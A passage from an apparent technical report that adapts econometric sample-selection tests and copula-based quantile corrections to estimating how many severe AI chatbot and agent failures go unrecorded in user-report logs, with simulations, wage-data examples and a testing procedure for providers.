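The researchers first estimate the weights with a flexible function that fits the moment condition. They then force every weight to be at least 1, since no recording rate can exceed 100%. Finally, they calculate the quantiles of the weighted wages.

| Daily wage in euros | 0.25 quantile | Median | 0.75 quantile |
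|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time workers only | 83.33 | 107.84 | 140.20 |
| Men, corrected | 80.39 | 103.92 | 135.29 |
| Women, full-time workers only | 67.65 | 91.18 | 113.73 |
| Women, corrected | 63.73 | 88.24 | 111.76 |
| Gender gap, full-time workers only | 19% | 15% | 19% |
| Gender gap, corrected | 21% | 15% | 17% |

Full-time workers had higher potential wages than other people throughout the range. The correction for women was largest at the bottom, at 5.8%, and was 1.7% at the 0.75 quantile. With other characteristics held constant, the median gender gap among people with little education rose from 3.6% to 10.7%. The unadjusted median gap in the table barely changed.

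Nobody knows the true wages of people outside full-time work, so the support for the method comes from simulations. In one set, about 35% of outcomes were missing, and whether an outcome was missing depended on its size. For the coefficient that selection distorted most, out of three in the equation for the median, nominal 95% intervals that ignored selection contained the true value about a third of the time, while those from the new method contained it about 97% of the time.

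For an analyst of severe failures, the main gap in this evidence is that it excludes the highest earners. Social security records don't show wages above a ceiling, so the researchers removed everyone whose earnings had ever been in the top 5%. The application therefore cannot show how well the method corrects an extreme quantile.

### Would financial stakes work?

Financial stakes almost certainly affect severity. An agent that pays the wrong supplier does more damage with a $50,000 invoice than with a $50 one. Stakes may also affect whether failures of equal severity are recorded. People with a lot of money at stake may check the result more carefully, and businesses may have a contact at the provider they can complain to. Higher stakes could also make recording less likely, because a $500 loss is obvious if the whole task was worth $500 but easy to miss in a $50,000 budget.

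Even a small effect of this kind matters. In the example above, suppose users are 5% more likely to report any given failure when the stakes are high. The recorded counts in high-stakes tasks then average 850.5 and 31.5. Solving the equations now gives a recording rate of 6.3% for severe failures instead of 3%, and the estimated number of severe failures is half the true number.

If users are 10% more likely to report, the solution gives severe failures a weight of zero, which is impossible, so the analyst would know the assumption is false. D'Haultfoeuille proved that the data can reject the assumption exactly when no recording function between 0 and 1 solves the equation. In this example, a 5% violation would therefore go undetected even with unlimited data. But if the analyst is confident that higher stakes can only make reports more likely, they can still use the estimated number of severe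 failures as a lower bound.

Random variation is a similarly large problem. The method relies on the difference between the two recorded totals, 894 and 840. That difference is 54, with a standard error of about 40. Even with only two severity levels, the provider would need many times more than 20,000 failures for a reliable estimate.

An item's price on a given day may be a better variable than the stakes of a task. If an agent sometimes books the wrong flight, the mistake costs more when fares are high, and an analyst can compare similar customers who asked for similar bookings. A provider could also lower the agent's spending limit for a random group of users, which would reduce severity without exposing anyone to greater risk. In both cases, the analyst could use a sample of failures of known severity to check whether recording rates still varied with the price or the limit. Neither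 variable would help with harms that don't involve money, such as the false beliefs some users formed in conversation with Claude.

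## Testing for selection at chosen quantiles

An analyst who has a credible excluded variable, such as a randomly assigned prompt to report failures, can test for selection at particular severities instead of on average. Selection can be much stronger in one part of the data than in another. In German wage data, Batbayar and colleagues found that correcting for selection lowered the estimated median daily wage by about €10.70 for highly educated men and €5.60 for highly educated women, but barely changed it for less educated men.

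### From latent ranks to recorded ranks

Ten percent of all failures are more severe than a failure at rank 0.9. In the Heckman example with two report buttons and ρ = −0.3, only 2.4% of the failures recorded with the ordinary button are more severe than that, and only 3.5% of those recorded with the larger button. The same failure would therefore have rank 0.976 in the first record and 0.965 in the second.

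Arellano and Bonhomme describe this shift with a function G. For a failure at rank τ among all failures with the same characteristics, and a propensity score of p, the rank among recorded failures is

G(τ, p) = C(τ, p) / p

The copula C(τ, p) is the share of all failures that rank no higher than τ in severity and no higher than p in resistance to being recorded. These are the recorded failures up to severity rank τ, so dividing by p gives their share of all recorded failures, G(τ, p). Without selection, C(τ, p) = τ · p, so G(τ, p) = τ and ranks do not shift.

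To get the 0.9 quantile of all failures, an analyst who knew G would look up the 0.965 quantile in the larger button's record. But the analyst sees only the two records. If F₁ and F₂ are the recorded distributions at propensity scores p₁ and p₂, then

F₁(F₂⁻¹(τ)) = G(G⁻¹(τ, p₂), p₁)

The left side takes the severity at rank τ in the second record and finds its rank in the first. The right side converts τ to a rank in the latent distribution, then converts that to a rank in the first record. Arellano and Bonhomme prove that comparisons like this contain all the information about G in the data. Any G that satisfies them fits the data, and each one implies a different latent distribution. The test needs an excluded variable because without one there is no second record to compare with the first.

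They give two conditions that would each determine G. The first is that some value of the excluded variable makes recording certain, which econometricians call *identification at infinity*. At p = 1 the record is complete, so its quantiles are the latent ones. This condition is plausible for some wage data. Among employed married men in their British sample, a tenth had an estimated propensity score above 0.979. The chatbot provider's highest score is 0.15. Using a classifier to send suspicious conversations to compulsory review would not help, because those conversations probably differ in severity from the rest. The provider would have to choose the fully reviewed group at random.

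The second condition is that propensity scores cover a continuous range and G is *real analytic* in p. Roughly, this means G is so smooth that its values on any short interval determine it everywhere, so its values between 5% and 15% would determine its value at 100%. This is a strong assumption to make about harm. In the earlier example where the worst 1% of failures never enter the record, G is the same at 5% and 15% and has to change somewhere before 100%. An analytic G cannot do that, so the condition rules out a case an analyst might worry about. A button with two sizes also gives only two propensity scores, not the continuous range the condition requires.

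### The first test

Testing for selection requires less than finding G. If there is no selection, G(τ, p) = τ at every p, so recorded failures with the same characteristics have the same severity quantiles whatever their propensity score. Corradi and Gutknecht test this implication. They assume that the excluded variable affects recorded severity only through the propensity score. The test has five steps:

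1. Use all failures in the log to estimate each one's propensity score from its characteristics X and the excluded variable.
2. Use the recorded failures to estimate the severity quantile at each chosen rank τ from X alone. Call this q̂(τ, X). Corradi and Gutknecht fit it locally, around each value of X, so they don't have to assume a straight line.
3. Check whether each recorded failure's severity is at or below its estimated quantile. A share τ of them should be, in every range of propensity scores. For a given range of p and X, the deviation is

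   S(τ) = (1/√n) · Σ [1{Yᵢ ≤ q̂(τ, Xᵢ)} − τ]

   where the sum covers the recorded failures in that range, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.
4. Take the largest deviation, in either direction, over all chosen quantiles and all ranges of p and X.
5. Find out how large that number gets by chance. For each recorded failure, replace the comparison in step 3 with a random draw that comes out as "below" with probability τ, whatever the propensity score. Recompute the largest deviation, with an adjustment for having estimated the quantiles from the same data. After several hundred repetitions, the value that only 5% of these simulated deviations exceed is the critical value.

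Suppose the two-button experiment yields 1,000 recorded failures, 250 with the ordinary button and 750 with the larger one. Of these, 100 lie above the 0.9 quantile. Without selection, about 25 of those 100 should come from the ordinary button and 75 from the larger one. With the selection in the Heckman example, the average split is 20 and 80. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time, so 1,000 failures are too few to detect the selection reliably. Detecting it 80% of the time at the 0.9 quantile alone would take about 5,000 recorded failures, about three times as many as a comparison of means would require.

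The choice of quantiles affects how well the test detects selection in the upper tail. Random variation in S(τ) is proportional to √(τ(1 − τ)), which is 0.5 at the median, 0.3 at the 0.9 quantile and 0.1 at the 0.99 quantile. Corradi and Gutknecht do not divide by this factor in their first test, so if the analyst includes every quantile, the critical value will mostly reflect noise near the median, and a deviation in the upper tail will seldom exceed it. An analyst interested in severe failures should test only high quantiles, which the method permits, or rescale the deviations first.

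### Simulated rejection rates

Corradi and Gutknecht simulated samples of 1,000 and 2,000 cases, with about half the outcomes observed. As in Arellano and Bonhomme, a positive ρ means that large outcomes tend to go missing. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis of no selection. The ranges cover three amounts of smoothing.

| Excluded variable | Cases | No selection (ρ = 0) | Moderate (ρ = 0.25) | Strong (ρ = 0.5) |
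|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 1,000 | 7–8% | 24–25% | 65–67% |
| Two values | 2,000 | 4–6% | 34–39% | 90–92% |
| Continuous | 1,000 | 7–9% | 38–39% | 89–90% |
| Continuous | 2,000 | 5–7% | 52–63% | 99% |

With a two-valued excluded variable, the test misses moderate selection more often than it finds it, even with 2,000 cases. The method explains little of this weakness. In that design, a typical case had about a 35% chance of being observed at one value of the excluded variable and 65% at the other, and even a simple comparison of mean outcomes would have detected moderate selection only about 45% of the time. The quantile test has somewhat less power than that comparison against this kind of selection, but it can also detect kinds that leave the mean unchanged.

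These simulations used only the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 quantiles and normally distributed errors. They are good evidence that the test works in the middle of a well-behaved distribution, but they did not cover the upper tail of a skewed one.

Corradi and Gutknecht also simulated data with no selection in which the excluded variable affected the outcome directly, so the model for the quantiles lacked a relevant predictor. With a two-valued variable, the test rejected in 99.7% of samples of 1,000 and in every sample of 2,000. The direct effect was large, at half a standard deviation of the error. This is about four times the difference in means that moderate selection produced, so the rejection rates in the two cases are not directly comparable. But the results show that the first test cannot distinguish selection from a failure of exclusion.

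### A second test near certain recording

The second test is meant to separate the two explanations. Selection cannot affect a failure that is certain to be recorded. Corradi and Gutknecht therefore look only at recorded cases with propensity scores close to one and check again whether a share τ of them falls at or below the estimated quantile. If not, they conclude that the model lacks a relevant predictor, though selection may also be present. They divide the deviation by an estimate of its variability so that the test can still work when few cases have scores near one.

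This reasoning has a problem if the analyst estimates the quantiles from all recorded cases, as in the 2021 version of the paper. Suppose half the recorded failures come from a group in which recording is certain, and 10% of that group exceed severity 100. The other half come from a group with a propensity score of 0.5, where selection has left only 6% above 100. In the combined record, 8% exceed 100, so 100 is the estimated 0.92 quantile. But only 90% of the fully recorded group are at or below it. With enough data, the second test would reject even though no predictor is missing from the model and selection is the only problem.

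The simulations are consistent with this. With moderate selection, no omitted predictor and a continuous excluded variable, a 5% test using a fairly wide window below one rejected 7% to 8% of the time with 1,000 cases and 9% to 13% with 2,000. A false rejection rate should not rise with sample size. Corradi and Gutknecht attribute the excess to the width of the window. A narrower window reduced the rate to about 7% or 8%, but it also leaves fewer cases for detecting anything.

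With a two-valued excluded variable, the second test hardly ever rejected wrongly, but it detected the half-standard-deviation effect in only about 8% to 18% of samples of 1,000 for the fixed windows tested.

A provider can check for a direct effect more simply by fully assessing a random sample of conversations, reported or not, and comparing severity between users who did and did not get the report prompt. Because the provider records every failure in that sample, a difference beyond chance would mean that the prompt itself affected severity.

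### British wages

Corradi and Gutknecht applied both tests to hourly wages from the UK's Family Expenditure Survey, part of the data Arellano and Bonhomme used. The excluded variable was the welfare income each person could expect if out of work, which varied with household composition, housing costs and policy. They tested nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Group | Wages observed | Quantile with largest deviation | First test, p-value | Second test, p-value |
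|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1995–1997 | 7,623 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Below 0.01 |
| Women, 1995–1997 | 7,761 | 0.3 | 0.32 | Not run |
| Men, 1998–2000 | 6,058 | 0.5 | 0.17 | Not run |
| Women, 1998–2000 | 5,931 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.83 |

They conclude that there was selection among women in 1998–2000, and that the result for men in 1995–1997 may come from a misspecified model instead. The evidence for women is weaker than they suggest. They say the first test rejects at any conventional level, but a p-value of 0.06 misses the usual 5% level. The second test for women used between 42 and 669 cases, depending on the window, so its failure to reject is not strong evidence that the model was right.

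For men, the second test's statistic was more than twice the critical value in every window. Selection alone could raise it, for the reason above, but probably not that much, because most men had jobs. An earlier test by the econometrician Toru Kitagawa, which Corradi and Gutknecht cite, suggested that out-of-work income may not be a valid excluded variable for some younger men. An invalid excluded variable would also explain the high statistic.

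The 0.9 quantile shows how much the choice of quantiles matters. In 1998–2000, the largest deviation there was 0.032 for both men and women, well below the 5% critical values of 0.049 and 0.051. But those critical values cover all nine quantiles. Random variation at the 0.9 quantile is about 60% of that at the median, so a deviation of 0.032 there is comparable to one of 0.053 at the median. A test planned for the 0.9 quantile alone would probably have rejected for both groups. Picking that quantile after seeing the table would be cheating, so an analyst should choose the quantiles in advance.

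### Whether a simple correction could work

Once a test has found selection, the analyst may want to return to Heckman's model to correct for it. *A test of the conditional independence assumption in sample selection models* (Huber and Melly, 2014) examines an assumption that this model shares with most of its successors. Among cases with the same propensity score, the unexplained part of the outcome must be independent of the characteristics X. For instance, its spread cannot differ between topics.

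Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 2 in personal conversations and 1 in coding help. For both topics, users flag 5% of failures and ρ = −0.3. The recorded mean is then too low by 1.24 for personal conversations and by 0.62 for coding help. Heckman's correction depends only on the propensity score, so it adds the same amount to both means, and the estimated difference between the topics is still off by 0.62.

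If the assumption holds, each characteristic shifts every quantile of severity by the same amount once the analyst controls for the propensity score. Huber and Melly test this by estimating each characteristic's effect at many quantiles and comparing it with the effect at the median. Their test statistic is either the largest difference or the average squared difference, and they get critical values by resampling.

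In a simulation with 1,600 cases, about half of them observed, the spread of the outcome increased slightly with one characteristic. The largest-difference test detected this increase 94% of the time when it covered the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95, but only 59% of the time when it covered 0.2 to 0.8. When the assumption was true, the test rejected it less than 5% of the time. Wider ranges also did better in simulations based on American wage data, though Huber and Melly warn that estimates far in the tails are unreliable.

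They then applied the test to 45,296 women in the 2011 Current Population Survey, with the number of children as the main excluded variable. The test rejected the assumption with a p-value of 0.000 in every version. The effects of work experience and of several levels of education differed most clearly between quantiles. This casts doubt on a standard use of Heckman's model. There is little reason to expect the assumption to hold for AI harm either, since losses from an agent that handles payments surely vary more than losses from one that edits text.

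This test checks a model rather than whether there is selection. Unequal effects across quantiles cause no problem if recording is unrelated to severity. If there is selection, unequal effects can make Heckman's correction wrong even for the average, so the analyst needs an assumption about the copula, a group that is certain to be recorded, or bounds. A rejection can also have other causes, such as an invalid excluded variable.

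The formal theory requires at least one continuous excluded variable, and a button size with only two values is not continuous. Huber and Melly used discrete variables with 77 different combinations of values, which they considered close enough to continuous. A provider could come closer to a continuous variable by randomly varying when its prompt appears.

### Severity on a five-level scale

All these methods assume that severity is continuous. With a five-level scale, the analyst can instead fix a severity level and ask about the share of failures at or below it.

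*Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo, 2018) models selection using a separate correlation ρ(y) at each severity level y. Heckman's model is the special case in which ρ(y) is the same at every level. For a single group of failures, the analyst observes the recording rate and, at each level, the share of recorded failures at or below it. These two numbers are not enough to determine the three unknowns at that level: a parameter for recording, a parameter for latent severity, and ρ(y). A two-valued excluded variable supplies the missing information if it changes the recording rate without changing latent severity or ρ(y).

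The analyst first fits the same probit as in Heckman's method, then fits a bivariate probit at each level and builds a confidence band that covers ρ(y) at all levels together. If the band excludes zero at some level, that is evidence of selection there. In British data for 1978 to 2013, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that higher potential wages went with a greater likelihood of working among single men and a lower likelihood among married women.

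*A Distribution Regression Approach to Censored Selection Models* (2025) extends the method to cases where the analyst observes an amount, such as hours worked, instead of only whether someone works. A two-valued excluded variable must meet the same conditions as in the original method.

With one randomised button and no other characteristics, the test simply compares the two records level by level. Suppose levels 4 and 5 make up 2% of all failures and ρ(y) is −0.3 at that cutoff. They would then make up 0.27% of the record with the ordinary button and 0.44% with the larger one. In a record of 1,000 failures, that is about one severe case with the ordinary button and three with the larger one, far too few to distinguish the two percentages.

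### A procedure for a provider

A provider with an interaction log and a randomised report prompt can use a simpler version of the first test, because the provider controls who gets the prompt.

1. Before anyone looks at the severities, write down the severity measure, the characteristics to hold fixed and the quantiles to test, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Use a measure with many possible values if there is one. With five levels, choose cutoffs such as "level 4 or above" instead of quantiles.
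2. Assign users at random to three groups: no prompt, one prompt, or a prompt followed by a reminder. Keep only the first recorded failure from each user, so that a few frequent reporters do not dominate.
3. Screen the log for likely failures in the same way for all three groups, and estimate the recording rate for each group and topic. If the rates barely differ, change the prompt before going on, because the test will have almost no power.
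4. Have staff score every recorded failure without knowing which group the user was in, and at the same interval after the conversation.
5. For each topic, combine the three groups and find the chosen quantiles of recorded severity.
6. Count how many recorded failures in each group lie above each quantile, and compare this with the number expected if the groups did not differ. Divide each difference by its standard error and keep the largest.
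7. Shuffle the group labels among recorded failures on the same topic and repeat step 6, at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This does the job of Corradi and Gutknecht's bootstrap.
8. Draw a random sample of conversations from each group, assess all of them for harm, and compare both the number of failures and their severity. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the prompt has changed the harm itself, and the provider cannot treat a rejection in step 7 as evidence of selection.

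## What a rejection or a non-rejection shows

If a provider follows this procedure with a single report prompt and recorded severities look the same with and without it, the p-value will be high, but severity may still affect recording. A failure has to pass several stages to be recorded, and a prompt may act on only one of them. If severe failures drop out at an earlier stage, the test may detect nothing, however many are missing.

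### Severe failures that users never notice

Let 1% of a chatbot's failures be severe. Users notice only 20% of these, perhaps because most of the others leave them with a false belief that they still hold, but they notice every other failure. They flag 5% of the failures they notice without a prompt and 15% with one, regardless of severity. With 100,000 failures in each group, the numbers are:

| | Severe | Others | Severe share |
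|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| Noticed | 200 | 99,000 | 0.2% |
| Recorded without the prompt | 10 | 4,950 | 0.2% |
| Recorded with the prompt | 30 | 14,850 | 0.2% |

The prompt triples the size of the record without changing its composition. In both records, the share of severe failures is a fifth of its true value, and comparing the records will not reveal this at any quantile or with any amount of data.

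The same thing happens whenever the prompt multiplies every failure's chance of being recorded by the same factor. Let r(y) be the recording function without the prompt, and let g(z) be that factor, which here is 1 without the prompt and 3 with it. If the prompt doesn't affect severity itself, the recorded distribution is

f(y | D = 1, z) = r(y) · g(z) · f(y) / (g(z) · E[r(Y)]) = r(y) · f(y) / E[r(Y)]

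The factor g(z) cancels, so recorded severity does not vary with z. This holds for any r(y), including one that is zero for the worst failures.

The converse is also true. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(D = 1 | y, z) = p(z) · f(y | D = 1, z) / f(y)

If the recorded distribution is the same for every z, the right-hand side is a function of z times a function of y. So the test checks whether the chance of recording has this product form. No selection is the special case in which r(y) is constant.

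Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) explain the problem in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* by counting unknowns and equations. With two severity levels and two groups, there are six unknown probabilities, but the data supply only five equations. In the example, the same two records could arise if users noticed every severe failure and only 0.2% of failures were severe, or if users noticed 5% of severe failures, 3.9% of failures were severe, and flagging rates were slightly different.

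Sun and colleagues prove that the unknowns can be recovered if severity and the prompt have separate, additive effects on the log-odds of recording. This helps little when recording is rare, because multiplying small odds is almost the same as multiplying small probabilities. Under their model, the prompt would raise the recording rate for severe failures from 1% to 3.28% instead of 3%, and the severe share of the record from 0.20% to 0.22%. Detecting that increase in the share 80% of the time would take nearly a million recorded failures in each group.

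### Why the formal guarantee does not apply

Corradi and Gutknecht write that failure to reject in their first test "rules out sample selection asymptotically", that is, as the sample grows without limit. The example seems to contradict this, but their null hypothesis is only that recorded quantiles don't vary over the range of propensity scores that the analyst tests. Concluding anything about the failures that neither group recorded requires a further assumption.

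Either of Arellano and Bonhomme's two conditions would be enough for identification, but the example meets neither. No group in it is certain to be recorded, since the highest propensity score is only 14.9%. If one were, r(y) · g(z) would equal 1 at every severity in that group, so r(y) would have to be constant.

G, which converts latent ranks to recorded ranks, is also not smooth enough to extrapolate. It maps rank 0.99, which separates severe failures from the rest, to 0.998 at every propensity score up to 0.992, the score at which the provider would have recorded every failure that users notice. Above that score, the value falls, reaching 0.99 when the record is complete.

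The example also shows that a nearly complete record can omit most of the tail, since a group could have 99.2% of its failures recorded and still lack 80% of the severe ones. Even among the British men with propensity scores above 0.979, up to 2.1% of wages could be missing, and those could include the entire top 1%.

Corradi and Gutknecht suggest that after a non-rejection the analyst may estimate quantiles from all the recorded cases. An analyst who did so here would report a severe share of 0.2% when the true share is 1%.

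### Designs that avoid the blind spot

A provider can write a prompt that helps users notice harm as well as report it, for example by asking whether the chatbot's advice cost them money. If this raised the share of severe failures that users notice from 20% to 40%, severe failures would make up 0.4% of recorded failures with the prompt and 0.2% without it. A test would need about 12,000 recorded failures in each group to detect this difference 80% of the time.

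Another option is to use a variable that changes severity but doesn't directly change recording, like the first wages that Batbayar and colleagues used. That method relies on differences in the overall recording rate, so it can detect selection even when a prompt has the same proportional effect on every failure.

The provider can also add a second way for failures to enter the record. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, show that an analyst can recover latent quantiles if the chance of being *missing* has a product form. In the blind spot, the chance of being *recorded* has that form, because a user must notice a failure and then flag it, and the two steps are independent. If staff independently review failures that users haven't flagged, a failure stays missing only when neither users nor staff report it, so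 the chance of being missing has a product form.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the additional recorded cases and those still missing have the same share of severe failures. With the prompt, 20 of the 9,920 additional cases are severe, or 0.2%, whereas 1.04% of the failures missing without the prompt are severe. The assumption is false here, and the formula returns the misleading 0.2%. If staff instead assessed a random tenth of all failures, they would add 9,504 cases, 99 of them severe, which gives the correct share of 1.04%.

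### How large a difference the test can detect

A test can also fail to reject because it has too few cases in the tail. Suppose the record contains 10,000 independent failures, half from each group. For a quantile that a share q of the combined record exceeds, the smallest difference between the groups that a 5% test detects 80% of the time is about

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2q(1 − q) / n)

where n is the number of recorded failures in each group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. At the 0.99 quantile, δ is 0.56 percentage points, so the test can detect shares of 0.72% and 1.28%.

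| Quantile of the combined record | Recorded failures above it | Split between groups detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 458 and 542 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 220 and 280 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36 and 64 |
| 0.999 | 10 | About 1 and 9 |

The formula is unreliable at the 0.999 quantile because there are only ten cases, so the last row comes from an exact calculation. A split of 8 to 2 between the groups would not be significant. The test would detect a difference 80% of the time only if one group produced about eleven times as many of these cases as the other.

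The selection in the Heckman example, with ρ = −0.3, would give shares of about 0.78% and 1.22% above the 0.99 quantile. The test would miss this selection about four times in ten.

Collecting 10,000 cases is also difficult. With recording rates of 5% and 15%, the provider would have to withhold the prompt from three-quarters of users to get equal groups, and it would need about 134,000 failures to record 10,000. At 10,000 failures a month, that would take more than a year, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then.

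Dependent cases make the test weaker still. Miller analyzed results from Anthropic's models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error, which allows for related questions, was 3.05 times the ordinary one. If the same ratio applied here, the split at the 0.99 quantile would have to be about 8 to 92 for the test to reject. An analyst who ignored the dependence would reject more than half the time when there was no selection. The ratio may be much smaller for a prompt assigned at random to individual users.

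Testing many quantiles creates a similar choice between false alarms and lost power. Goldman and Kaplan (2017), in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values*, note that separate 5% tests at many quantiles can produce at least one false rejection 30% of the time. Choosing three quantiles in advance and dividing the 5% between them limits false rejections and loses fairly little power. The detectable split at the 0.99 quantile widens only from 36 and 64 to 34 and 66.

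The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the standard test for comparing whole distributions, is a poor alternative. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, without adjusting for how small gaps in the tail must be. With 5,000 cases in each group, it rejects only if the gap exceeds about 2.7 percentage points. Putting all 100 of the worst cases in one group would create a gap of only 2 points. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) also found extremely low power for this test in simulations where the distributions differed in the tails.

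Goldman and Kaplan propose a test that is equally sensitive across the distribution, which suits this problem better. But it assumes independent, unweighted cases, so an analyst would have to adapt it for repeated reports from the same users.

### Rejections without selection

A *changed mix of users* can cause a rejection. For instance, a provider might release the prompt on phones before computers, or the prompt might drive some people away. Comparing different years is riskier because the failures themselves may have changed as much as the reporting. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues imply that chatbots responded harmfully in about 60% of 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, but in only a third of 12 million in 2025.

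The provider can check for this by comparing the topic, language, device and length of all likely failures in the two groups, including unrecorded ones. It can also run the same test on data from before the prompt was introduced. A difference between the groups in that data cannot be due to the prompt.

An *omitted predictor* can cause a rejection even when the groups are identical. The provider has 8,000 coding failures, 40 of them severe, and 2,000 personal ones, 160 of them severe. Users flag 5% of both kinds without a prompt, but 10% of coding failures and 30% of personal ones with a prompt, regardless of severity. The severe share of the record rises from 2% to 3.7% only because the prompt increases the proportion of personal conversations in it.

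The analyst can check this by repeating the comparison within each topic, and here the difference disappears. The analyst should do the same for any other characteristic in the log that might affect both severity and the response to the prompt. If the log doesn't record such a characteristic, the analyst cannot adjust for it, and the dependence it creates counts as selection.

*Different scoring* is the hardest cause to spot in the data. A prompt that asks users to describe the harm gives reviewers details that an ordinary flag would not. Suppose reviewers rate 1% of cases at the top severity level without the prompt, and the extra detail leads them to raise 1 in 150 of the others to that level. The top-level share rises to about 1.7%, and a test with 5,000 cases in each group would reject about 80% of the time.

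Reviewers can check for this by rescoring a mixed sample from both groups using only the conversations, not the users' reports. If the difference disappears, the scoring probably caused it. But some harms are visible only in the reports, so the provider may need to ask users in both groups the same follow-up questions.

### What a genuine rejection leaves open

Once these checks and the random sample described in the procedure have ruled out other causes, a rejection shows that recording depends on severity, but not whether severe failures are under-reported overall.

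In the example where users notice only 20% of severe failures, suppose that without a prompt they flag 10% of the severe failures they notice and 5% of the others. The prompt raises both rates to 15%. As the record grows, the severe share of it falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. The true share is still 1%, but an analyst might infer from the fall that users over-report severe failures and that a complete record would contain an even smaller share.

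The prompt shows what kind of failure gets recorded when users have more encouragement to report, but it gives no direct information about failures that would still go unrecorded.

| Test result | What the analyst can conclude | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection, and the test could have missed an important difference | Nothing about selection in the tail | Collect more cases, or test a lower quantile for partial evidence |
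| No rejection in a large enough sample, but many failures remain unrecorded | The prompt changed recording about equally at the tested severities; severe failures may be missing from both groups | Audit a random sample, or report bounds |
| No rejection in a large enough sample, and one randomly chosen group has a complete record | Little sign of selection at the tested quantiles | Estimate severity from the complete group |
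| Rejection, but a check finds another cause | The test does not establish selection | Fix the problem and repeat the test |
| Rejection, and the checks find no other cause | Recording depends on severity, but the direction among unrecorded failures is unknown | Estimate a corrected distribution and compare it with bounds or an audit |

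## Estimating the corrected severity distribution

A provider that has found selection and ruled out other causes can try to estimate the severity distribution of all its failures, including the unrecorded ones. Arellano and Bonhomme's method does this by estimating G, the function that converts latent ranks to recorded ones.

### Three steps

1. Estimate each failure's propensity score from the log, usually with the same probit as in Heckman's method.
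2. Choose a copula family and try many values of its parameter. For each value, calculate the shifted rank G(τ, p) of every recorded failure at several ranks τ, and fit the corrected quantiles q̂(τ, X) that follow from these. With the right value, recorded failures fall at or below each corrected quantile as often as the copula predicts, at high and low propensity scores alike. The analyst therefore keeps the value that brings this sum over recorded failures and ranks closest to zero:

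   Σ p(Zᵢ) · [1{Yᵢ ≤ q̂(τ, Xᵢ)} − G(τ, p(Zᵢ))]

3. Using that value, fit whichever quantiles are of interest.

Steps 2 and 3 use a modified quantile regression. An ordinary regression for the 0.99 quantile penalises a case above the fitted line 99 times as heavily as a case the same distance below it. The modified regression replaces 0.99 with the shifted rank, which differs from case to case.

Arellano and Bonhomme tried 200 parameter values and used the nine deciles in step 2. An analyst who did the same would learn about dependence only from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile, and the choice of copula family would determine the dependence at the 0.99 quantile.

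The *Frank copula*, which they used, has one parameter, θ:

C(τ, p) = −(1/θ) · ln[1 + (e^(−θτ) − 1)(e^(−θp) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

A θ of 1.8 gives a rank correlation of 0.29 between severity and resistance to being recorded, about the same as in the Heckman example. With the ordinary button, p is 0.05. At τ = 0.99 the formula gives C = 0.04981, so G = 0.04981 / 0.05 = 0.9962. With the larger button, G is 0.9959. In a record with 250 failures from the ordinary button and 750 from the larger one, about four failures would lie above the true 0.99 quantile, compared with ten if there were no selection. The corrected estimate would therefore depend on the severities of the four or five worst recorded cases.

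Step 2 is slow because 200 parameter values and nine deciles require 1,800 regressions, which the analyst has to repeat on hundreds of resampled data sets to measure uncertainty. *Fast Algorithms for Quantile Regression with Selection* (Pereda-Fernández, 2024) presents an algorithm that starts from a coarse set of quantiles and replaces cases far from the fitted line with summary points. It cut the computing time by a factor of about 45 to 125 in simulations with 10,000 or 20,000 cases.

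Pereda-Fernández also found that standard software can stop before reaching the best fit, most often at quantiles far from the median. In one simulation, stopping early changed the copula parameter only from 0.40 to 0.38 but caused some large errors near the tails. Analysts of severe failures should therefore raise the software's iteration limit.

### British wages

Arellano and Bonhomme applied the method to 77,630 men and 89,848 women surveyed in the UK between 1978 and 2000, using out-of-work income as the excluded variable. In the table, a negative correlation means people with higher potential wages were more likely to work.

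| Group | Rank correlation between potential wage and resistance to working | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Married men | −0.24 | −0.35 to −0.06 |
| Single men | −0.79 | −0.84 to −0.42 |
| Married women | −0.17 | −0.30 to −0.01 |
| Single women | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.16 |

The correction mattered most for low-paid men. Among men with jobs, the 0.1 quantile of wages rose by 10% over the period, but the corrected quantile hardly changed. Men's employment fell from 92% to 80%, and the men who stopped working tended to have low potential wages, so wages among those still working looked higher. The correction was smaller in the middle and at the top of the wage distribution. After correction, the gap between men's and women's wages fell from 45% to 18% at the 0.1 quantile and from 39% to 24% at the 0.9 quantile.

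These results barely depended on the copula. A two-parameter version of the Frank copula and a *Gaussian copula*, which has the same dependence as Heckman's model but lets wages follow any distribution, both gave similar wage quantiles. For men, even the bounds implied by the fitted model were narrow. For women, who were less likely to work, the bounds became extremely wide when Arellano and Bonhomme left out the most extreme 1% of out-of-work income values.

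### Why the copula matters more in a sparse record

An AI analyst should expect the choice of copula to matter more than it did for the British men, because most of those men had jobs, whereas the chatbot provider records only 5% to 15% of failures.

Suppose the true dependence is Gaussian, as in the Heckman example with ρ = −0.3. The true median severity then has rank 0.74 in the ordinary button's record and 0.69 in the larger button's record. An analyst who assumes a Frank copula can match both ranks, but only with a θ of about 5, which implies much stronger selection. The analyst would then estimate that 72% of all failures are worse than the true median, when only 50% are, and that about 30% are worse than the true 0.9 quantile, when only 10% are.

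When recording is rare, a Frank copula comes close to the product form described earlier. Raising the recording rate from 5% to 15% then hardly changes the mix of recorded failures, so even a modest difference between the two records requires a very large θ. The analyst would have a credible excluded variable and a good fit at the median, but a badly wrong severity distribution.

### A separate correlation at each severity

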